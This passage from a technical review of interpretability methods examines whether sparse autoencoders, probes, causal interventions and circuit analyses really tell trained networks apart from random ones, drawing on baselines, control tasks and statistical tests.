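where $u$ has length one and is at right angles to $d_0$. Training can choose $u$ freely. The learned part therefore has length 0.6, which is far from negligible in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. By pointing $u$ at a feature, training can give almost any latent a cosine of about 0.6 with it.

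Korznikov and colleagues argue that such an SAE can't represent particular features. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below one in $10^{315}$. The calculation shows that no latent can point exactly at the feature. It doesn't rule out several latents doing so together. If $n$ latents share the same learned part $u$, have unrelated starting directions, and are equally active, the sum of their directions has a cosine with $u$ of about

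$$\frac{0.6\,n}{\sqrt{0.36\,n^2 + 0.64\,n}}.$$

That is 0.6 for one latent, 0.83 for four and 0.92 for ten, because the random parts cancel and the learned part adds up. It is unknown whether soft-frozen SAEs do this. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder mainly selects useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed it.

The frozen decoder's explained variance of 0.57 was partly due to how its directions were chosen. They came from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they favoured the directions in which activations vary most. When every direction was equally likely, explained variance dropped to 0.43.

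The best evidence for their conclusion comes from tightening the limit on the soft-frozen decoder:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Length of the learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The learned part shrinks by almost half, but the scores for probing and causal editing hardly change. These two scores are evidently poor measures of how far the dictionary has moved from its random start. Ordinary SAEs may also rely on their starting directions more than expected. In one normal training run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the training, when most directions had barely moved, and it was 0.86 at the end.

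So the experiment supports the claim that an SAE can do well on the usual scores with only partly learned directions, as long as its encoder learns normally. This is a weaker claim than "random baselines match trained SAEs".

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations with about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had the ideal settings for this data, with 3,200 latents and 20 active at a time. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction was close enough to the feature's direction.

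When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

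The score can be so misleading because some features are much more common than others. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can get most of the way to a respectable explained variance by finding only those features. Someone looking for a rare feature, such as one connected with deception, couldn't tell from the score that the SAE had missed it.

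This is stronger evidence than the frozen baselines provide, because the score was the same for all four types and the truth was very different. It should not be pushed too far, though. On another artificial benchmark with correlated features, called SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues found low recovery again for every type except TopK. But with 20 active latents, the ranking by explained variance was exactly the ranking by recovery:

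| SAE type | Explained variance | Average cosine between each feature and its closest latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

An explained variance of 0.8 therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found the features, but a difference in explained variance between two SAEs may still be informative.

Korznikov and colleagues draw one inference that doesn't follow. On real activations, frozen versions of TopK scored close to the trained version, as with the other types. They conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data. But they had just argued that these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, the scores also can't show that TopK has failed to find them in a real model.

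### The dead salmon

A mismatch between score and claim is one of several ways an explanation can go wrong, and the others need different remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four of them. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

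The fault was statistical. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. With 10,000 volumes and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, about 500 would appear active in any brain, even a dead one. Researchers avoid this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests, but the salmon analysis deliberately omitted this correction.

The paper does the same with a random BERT network. Besides training a probe, the researchers took the main directions in which the activations varied at each layer and checked whether any correlated with the sentiment of the 300 film-review sentences. Several passed the usual 5% significance threshold. The researchers didn't correct for the number of tests, and they expect that the correlations would disappear with such a correction.

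No correction removes the probe's success, and here the comparison with the salmon fails. The photographs could not affect a dead brain, so every finding in the salmon was false, whereas a random BERT does receive the sentences, and its activations therefore carry some information about sentiment.

The four failures are:

- Estimation error, where the result depends on accidents such as the sample or the random seed, or on a missing correction like the salmon's.
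- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measure and claim, where the quantity that someone measured is not the one the claim is about.

The correlations in the random BERT are a case of estimation error. The probe is a case of mismatch if someone presents it as evidence of learning, and the scores for SAEs on random networks are mostly the same kind of problem. The artificial activations are closer to a case of non-identifiability, because four types of SAE fitted the data about equally well with very different dictionaries.

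The third reading is about the last item on the list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparison with random networks as the main remedy for it and proposes a formal test. But the paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and cites work that found many incompatible circuits (small sub-networks that account for a behaviour) for the same toy model. If that is right, correcting the claims won't be enough. A researcher who says only that a latent is one way to describe the activations, and not that it shows what the network has learned, still can't give a reason for preferring its dictionary to another that fits equally well.

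### Can a tool be better than its score?

On the third reading, the fault lies with the scores and not the tools, but people choose their tools by these scores. Korznikov and colleagues concentrated on BatchTopK and JumpReLU partly because these types did best on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations that includes several of the scores in question. If the scores don't measure whether an SAE has found what the network learned, then choosing the highest-scoring designs has not favoured SAEs that find it. There would then be little reason to think the tools are sound, and the third reading would no longer differ from the first.

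Defenders can answer that a lack of good evidence for a tool is not good evidence against it. Researchers have derived why guided backpropagation's map barely depends on the class, but there is no comparable derivation for SAEs. Two checks that don't rely on the doubtful scores also separated trained networks from random ones. The first was reconstructing the chess board, and the second was predicting which tokens a latent promotes in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Both suggest that SAEs find at least some of what a network has learned.

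That answer works for auto-interpretability scores, which play no part in training an SAE, but not for explained variance. An SAE is trained largely to reduce its reconstruction error, so explained variance is nearly the same as its training objective. In the artificial data with uneven frequencies, three types of SAE met that objective but missed more than 90% of the features. If explained variance is the wrong measure of success, those SAEs were also trained towards the wrong target, which is a fault in the tool.

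The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to use an SAE. Suppose a safety team searches a model for signs of deception and finds a latent with a suitable description and a score of 0.9. If the score is uninformative, the team can't rely on the latent, even if the SAE is right. Better scores would help the team only if SAEs find learned features, and for most latents in large language models nobody has run the kind of outside check that worked for chess.

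## Does the structure come from the input or from the network?

In Pythia-6.9B with fully re-randomized weights, a latent at layer 20 is active on the token "Stark". This might be because of the text, the transformer architecture, or this network's particular weights. Much of the disagreement between the readings depends on which of these is the cause. If the text alone would have produced the latent, a similar latent in a trained network is no evidence of learning.

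### Three sources of structure

An activation is the result of three things, which one can write as

$$h = F_A(x;\,W),$$

where $x$ is the input, $A$ is the architecture and $W$ is the list of weights. To find out what an explanation depends on, a researcher changes one of them and keeps the other two.

| Source | What it contributes to the "Stark" latent | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
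| Input | When the latent is active | Fresh random noise for every token |
| Architecture | Why the token is still readable at layer 20 | A network with different wiring, or no network at all |
| Particular weights | The latent's direction in activation space | New random weights |

Different parts of one explanation can therefore come from different sources. If the random weights were drawn again, we would expect to find another latent for "Stark", but pointing in a different direction.

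Embeddings complicate this question because they are also weights, applied before the first layer. Trained embeddings place words with similar uses near each other, so a network with trained embeddings and random layers has still learned something about words. Heap and colleagues used two re-randomized versions, one with trained embeddings and one without, to separate this kind of learning from the rest.

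In their experiments, learned weights were neither necessary for well-described latents nor enough without regular input.

### Random sentence encoders

Researchers who use probes faced this question years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) studied encoders, which are networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They created ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences.

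One of their encoders was an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and then takes the largest value of each entry across all words. They tested it with random weights and after training on several tasks, including translation. Every version received the same trained word vectors. As a baseline with no network, they averaged the word vectors of each sentence. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

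| Property | Guessing | Average of word vectors | Random LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words is present | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two adjacent words have been swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |

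The network contributes almost nothing to predicting the tense of the main verb. Most verbs in a sentence share a tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb has the majority tense. A probe can therefore infer its tense from the other verbs, using only an average of word vectors.

An average of word vectors can't reveal whether two words were swapped, because it is the same in any order. The random LSTM can detect some swaps because it processes the words in sequence, so this ability comes from the architecture. Training raised the score for sentence structure by 10 points but made the individual words much harder to recover. A trained network discards some of its input, so a random network can score higher on a probe just because it retains more of that input.

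Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, measured how much of an encoder's success came from its training. They turned sentences into vectors of 4,096 numbers using three kinds of random encoder. The first multiplied each word vector by a random matrix, the second was an LSTM, and the third was an echo state network, a recurrent network in which the influence of earlier words fades. They trained only a simple classifier on top.

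On ten standard tasks, the best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on human-labelled sentence pairs. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, although SkipThought used older word vectors. In a further experiment, Wieting and Kiela also made the word vectors random, so only the classifier was trained.

| Task (accuracy in percent) | Random word vectors, no encoder | Trained word vectors, best random encoder | Trained word vectors, InferSent |
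|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 72.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 88.5 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Type of question | 85.0 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

For film reviews, guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Knowing which words occur adds 22 points, trained word vectors add another 6, and a trained encoder adds 1.6. This makes the sentiment probe's result on a random BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* much less surprising. Across all ten tasks, trained word vectors added 5.4 points on average, about three times InferSent's advantage over the best random encoder.

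### A score that came from neither

One of Conneau and colleagues' results doesn't fit any of the three sources. They replaced a noun or verb in half of the sentences, for example "ploy" with "spoonful", and the probe had to detect the change. It scored 73.3% with the random LSTM, 73.2% with the one trained to translate, and 54.2% with the average of word vectors. A random network hasn't learned which words make sense together, so they suspected that the architecture had some helpful bias.

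Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored only 49.7% on the same task, no better than guessing. They used different word vectors and a simpler classifier, but those differences may not fully explain the low score. When Conneau and colleagues used the LSTM's last state instead of the largest values, the random version scored 51.1% and none of the trained ones exceeded 55.6%. The extra 20 points seem to come from the step that takes the largest values.

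Wieting and Kiela found a flaw in how some earlier encoders carried out this step. Software processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros. If it includes the padding when taking the largest value, negative entries become zeros. In one set of film reviews, this affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those were positive, so a classifier could use the zeros as a clue. They show this for other tasks and do not connect it to the replaced words, so it is only a possible explanation. But the flaw shows that a random network can also score well because of the experimenter's code.

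### Why a probe can succeed on random features

A probe that does well on a random encoder need not be making a mistake. If $Y$ is some property of the input, such as its tense, then the information about $Y$ in the activations obeys

$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;x).$$

No layer, trained or random, can add information about the input, and a wide random layer usually loses little. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation keeps all the information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

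A layer can change how easy the information is to read. Suppose $a$ is 1 if a sentence contains the word "rain" and 0 otherwise, and $b$ does the same for "snow". A linear probe on $a$ and $b$ cannot detect sentences with exactly one of the two words, because each word's weight would have to exceed the probe's threshold, and then the sum of the two weights would exceed it too.

We can now add two neurons with arbitrary weights, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-3b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2a+b)$. Their values are (2, 0) for "rain" alone, (0, 1) for "snow" alone, and (0, 0) for both or neither. A linear probe can add the two values and check whether the sum is above 0.5. The neurons compute a few arbitrary combinations of the inputs and have not learned anything about weather. Training the probe finds the useful combinations.

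A linear probe can combine thousands of random neurons in so many ways that it can memorize many labels. Thomas Cover proved that a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can perfectly fit half of all possible yes-or-no labellings of $2d$ points in general position, a theorem that Wieting and Kiela cite as a motivation. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,192 points. Researchers guard against memorization by testing on new sentences, but these consist mostly of words the probe has already seen, so a probe that has memorized a label for each word can still do well.

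### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured this kind of memorization. In their main task, a probe labeled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These labels don't follow any grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

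The probes took their input from the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. On another task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe scored slightly higher on the nonsense version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

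Comparing representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

The same reasoning should help separate trained networks from random ones. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe on a random encoder can do well by memorizing each word's usual label. But memorizing would also give it a high score on the control task, and thus low selectivity. This is an inference from how the test works. Hewitt and Liang recommend using selectivity alongside random baselines.

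*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using the control task as one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The ideal way to solve the control task is therefore just to memorize each word's label, which makes the task unlike any real language task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had favored the prompt-based probe. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels comes entirely from the probe, since each label depends on the word's identity, which the representation contains.

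This objection weakens selectivity as a measure of the probe, but it is almost an advantage for finding the source of the structure, because control accuracy then shows how well a probe can do using only the word's identity.

The control has to match the shortcut available in the input, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching in early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their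 performance.

### Description length

Accuracy after training also doesn't show how hard it was for the probe to learn the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that includes this difficulty. It is the number of bits one person would need to send the labels, as compactly as possible, to another person who already has the same activations. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough.

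One way to do this is to send the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first $n_1$ labels without compression. Both people then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. With $K$ possible labels, the total is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i\ge 1}\;\sum_{j=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j\mid h_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $n_i$ labels. Another version counts the bits for describing the probe's own weights.

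Suppose 800 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 800, and the first block takes one bit per label. In this invented example, the later blocks take 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits per label with a trained encoder, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with a random one. The total is 100 + 30 + 40 + 80 = 250 bits with the trained encoder and 100 + 80 + 100 + 80 = 360 bits with the random one. Both probes predict equally well by the end, so a final test would show no difference, but the description is longer with the random encoder because its probe needed more examples to reach that level.

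There is evidence that real encoders differ in this way. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that training the probe on a small dataset was an effective way to distinguish trained representations from random ones. With few examples, the probe can't memorize enough words to compensate for what a random encoder lacks.

The description-length paper used Hewitt and Liang's data and one of their least selective probes, which had two hidden layers and a selectivity of 4.2. It argues that description length, unlike accuracy with a control task, doesn't require careful tuning of the probe. But a short description doesn't prove that a network learned something, because a property that depends on a few common words would also be quick to learn from random features. One also has to measure the description length for a random network and compare the two.

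### Chess and Othello

The chess result from the start of this report is the clearest case of SAEs distinguishing a trained network from a random one. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. Both models received only lists of moves.

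They checked the SAEs' latents against facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". To measure coverage, they took the highest F1 score that any latent achieved for each fact and averaged these scores across facts. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision, then used only those latents to rebuild the boards in 1,000 other games.

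| SAE or probe | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random networks' coverage scores, though higher than their reconstruction scores, needn't reflect any information about the board. A latent that is active on every position has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for a fact that is true in a fraction $p$ of positions. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 facts are true at once, so such a latent would average up to 0.08. In Othello, where the board is about half full on average, it would average up to about 0.4. The random networks scored 0.11 in chess and 0.27 in Othello, which is close to what such a latent could achieve in chess and below what it could achieve in Othello.

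SAEs on random networks do badly here but well on text. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because language is sparse in a way that matches its meaning, since a given concept turns up rarely. They argue that a useful concept in a board game, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

Rarity can't be the main reason for these results. At most about 4% of the chess facts are true at any time, compared with up to half of the Othello facts. If rarity were the main reason, the random network should have done worse on Othello than on chess, but its reconstruction score was slightly better on Othello.

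The other half of the suggestion, that sparse structure in text matches meaning, fits the evidence better. A chess transcript is also sparse, but it records moves rather than the state of the board. The string "Nf3" shows that a knight has just moved to f3. Whether the knight is still there twenty moves later depends on every move since, so no single token contains the answer. Finding it requires tracking the board, which a random network has not learned to do. In ordinary text, many of the concepts people look for have their own words, so a latent that follows one word already gets a sensible description.

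Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the SAEs succeed by finding structure in the trained model's learned representation of the board. The comparison supports this, but their main results include a linear probe only for the trained network. The board position follows from the moves, so a random network may well preserve some information about it in a form that an SAE doesn't isolate. A probe on the random network would show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the SAE.

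### Lookup tables and clusters

For language models, the simplest alternative to a learned feature is a lookup table with one entry per token. Heap and colleagues cite Dooms and Wilhelm (2024), who observed that many SAE latents are active on only one or a few tokens. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had enough latents for five per token in the vocabulary. Before the first layer, a lookup table would reconstruct every activation perfectly, whether or not the embeddings were trained.

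One can measure how far such a table would get at later layers. Let $\bar h_t$ be the average activation at a layer when the current token is $t$, let $p_t$ be the frequency of that token, and let $\bar h$ be the overall average. The share of the variance that the token alone explains is

$$R = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,\lVert \bar h_t-\bar h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

If $R$ is 0.6 and an SAE's explained variance is 0.8, a table that ignores all context would achieve three quarters of the SAE's score. $R$ is therefore a much better baseline than zero for judging that score, although this doesn't mean that three quarters of the latents are trivial.

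Clustering is a more general alternative explanation. The k-means algorithm groups the activations around a fixed number of centres and replaces each activation with its nearest centre. This is like an SAE in which only one latent is active at a time, always at a fixed strength. K-means can't represent an activation as a combination of several features, so it can get good results without superposition.

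In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, k-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance when it had as many centres as the SAEs had latents. Basic SAEs did about as well, and better ones often exceeded 90%. Explaining 80% of the variance is weak evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, because grouping similar activations can also achieve this. The experiment doesn't show whether the groups follow individual tokens, in which case a random network would have them too, or meanings that the network learned to separate.

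### What the embeddings alone could supply

The more closely a property is tied to individual words, the more of a trained network's explanation one can get without its trained layers. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a random encoder using trained word vectors came within 1.6 points of a trained encoder. In chess, a random network revealed almost nothing about the positions of the pieces.

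SAE latents in language models cover both ends of this range. In the later layers of Pythia-6.9B, the printed latents from the network with trained embeddings and random layers were as narrow as those from the fully re-randomized one. Trained embeddings were not enough to produce the broad latents, such as the one for parts of actresses' names, so the trained layers probably contribute to these. In the early layers, a lookup table could account for many of the trained network's latents, which are nearly as narrow as the random ones.

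We can't tell from the fuzzing score whether the structure comes from the input or from the network. Giving the random network trained embeddings didn't raise its average score, so a good score doesn't seem to require even learned word meanings.

Biderman and colleagues call separating data structure from computation an open problem, and they note that the choice of texts can also cause errors. They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that neurons and directions in BERT can appear to encode a simple concept because the dataset covers only a narrow range of text. None of the controls so far would catch this if the researcher used the same narrow dataset throughout. For example, the "Security" latent in the trained Pythia-6.9B might respond to the computing sense of the word or to the word itself, and testing it on passages about airport security or social security would help show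 which.

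## Does the explanation describe what the network computes?

We can know where a latent's pattern comes from without knowing what the network does with it. An explanation of a computation must correctly predict what would happen if an activation were different. Researchers test this with interventions, in which they change an activation, run the rest of the network, and check whether the result matches the prediction.

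The second reading would be much stronger if explanations of random networks passed such tests. Some get perfect scores, but in the clearest case the scores come from the testing procedure, not the network.

### Swapping one variable

Suppose a network reads four symbols and has to answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm for this computes two variables. $P$ is 1 if the first two symbols are equal and 0 if they aren't, and $Q$ is defined the same way for the last two. The algorithm then answers yes if $P = Q$.

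For the input AABC, $P$ is 1 and $Q$ is 0, so the answer is no. For DEFG, both are 0. If we run the algorithm on AABC but replace $P$ with its value from DEFG, the answer changes to yes. To do the same to the network, we run it on both inputs and copy the part of the activation that supposedly stores $P$ from the DEFG run into the AABC run. If the algorithm describes the network, the network's answer should also change to yes. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

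There may be no single neuron for $P$. Say a layer has two neurons, $h_1 = P + Q$ and $h_2 = P - Q$, and the later layers output yes when $h_2$ is 0. The activation is then (1, 1) for AABC and (0, 0) for DEFG. If we copy only the first neuron's value from DEFG into AABC, we get (0, 1), and the network still outputs no. But $(h_1+h_2)/2$ equals $P$ and $(h_1-h_2)/2$ equals $Q$. If we convert AABC's activation to these two numbers, replace the first with its value from DEFG, and convert back, we get (0, 0), and the network outputs yes.

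A reversible conversion like this is called an alignment map. Researchers usually train it so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

### A perfect score on a task the network can't do

Most studies use linear alignment maps, like the one in the example. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this restriction. They prove that some map perfectly matches the network to any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

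1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

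Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption. But such a transformer normally fails the fifth, so the theorem doesn't cover random networks. The evidence about them comes from experiments.

One experiment used the matching task above, with short vectors in place of symbols and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. In the trained network, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggested that $P$ and $Q$ were harder to find there. With non-linear maps, which were small reversible neural networks, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. When the network had random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

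The other experiment used language models and a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, and one then gives something to the other, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABBA, as they do here, or ABAB. It answers with the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. Replacing the variable's value with the one from an ABAB sentence changes the answer to "Kristi".

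Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, making the swaps at the middle layer. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% at every size when the weights were random. The two smallest models scored lower trained than random. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to separate them.

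The model with 410 million weights could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, so its score does not show when the model learned the task.

### The map does the work

This can happen even with a useless network, such as one that answers no to every input in the matching task. We take four inputs, one for each combination of $P$ and $Q$, and choose a map that converts the first input's activation to the pair (1, 1), the second's to (2, 2), and so on. We then declare that the first number stores $P$.

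Swapping the first number produces mixed pairs such as (3, 1), which no input produces on its own. The map must convert each mixed pair back into an activation, but we can choose which one. If the algorithm's answer for a mixed pair is yes, we can pick an activation for which the network answers yes, even if no real input leads to that activation. Six of the 12 mixed pairs need a yes. As long as enough activations lead to each answer, every swap succeeds and the IIA is 100%. This happens because the map contains all the right answers, even though the network has not compared any symbols.

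Sutter and colleagues use the same idea with real activations in their proof, and they describe the resulting map as an extreme form of overfitting.

In the example, if we swap $P$ with its value from the same input, the pair stays (1, 1) and the map returns the original activation. The network then outputs "no", as it always did. It gives the algorithm's answers only when someone intervenes. The formal definition of a causal abstraction, which IIA is meant to test, also requires the network and algorithm to match without interventions. A random network that can't do the task fails that requirement, so its perfect IIA is no evidence that it implements the algorithm.

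When a network does solve the task, a better check is to test the explanation on new material, because comparing ordinary answers doesn't help. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, and the IIA was low. The map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the ABAB or ABBA pattern.

A low score doesn't prove that the algorithm is wrong, either. For the matching task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first vector into its inner variable. The IIA stayed around 50% even with non-linear maps, although their theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. When they reduced the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted over 99% of them. So the low score probably reflects what this kind of map can learn, rather than what the network contains.

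Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the model with 410 million weights, their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. Using only linear maps also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which may be what a researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards trusting the linear result but say they can't justify this formally. They recommend linear maps to researchers who have independent reasons to expect linear features.

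Probes have the same problem, because a powerful classifier can learn labels that the network never computed. Interventions were meant to improve on probes by testing how the network uses its information, but they lose this advantage if the researcher can train an arbitrarily complex map to make them succeed.

### Many explanations for six neurons

Even without flexible maps, many explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations and check each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

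There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is "$a$ or $b$, but not both", which needs a step that detects when both inputs are 1. Another is "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$", which doesn't need that step. The two always give the same answer, but they describe different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and then for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical step. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could store the algorithms' variables. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with an IIA of 100%, including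 matches for both algorithms.

These numbers probably overstate how many different mechanisms the network contains. A search through all circuits will count a circuit twice if it works equally well with and without some connection. Two circuits may also both be real, with one as a backup for the other. But we can't dismiss the two algorithms this way, because they have different steps.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the densest circuits. The median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

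Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Large language models do many tasks at once, so they may have fewer rival explanations than these toy networks. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

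These counts are all for trained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that the exhaustive searches also found many incompatible explanations for random networks. This is less surprising given that a trained network can have thousands, and it suggests that the random-network test exposes a problem that also affects explanations of trained networks.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

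A circuit may reproduce a behaviour only because it contains most of the network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests of whether this is true of a proposed circuit, and applies them to six circuits from earlier research. Two came from transformers built to run a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models, and their tasks were repeating an earlier sequence (induction), completing Python documentation, naming a year later than a given one, and identifying the indirect object.

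There were three strict tests:

- In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- In the independence test, the performance of what remains after removing the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- In the minimality test, removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant connection, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

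The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, the documentation circuit passed only the test for minimality, and the other two passed none. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and about 20% of those in the circuit for indirect objects, without making either circuit less faithful to the model.

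They also ran a looser test of whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits from the same model. The circuits for years and indirect objects beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. A circuit can therefore be far from perfect and still capture something specific about the network.

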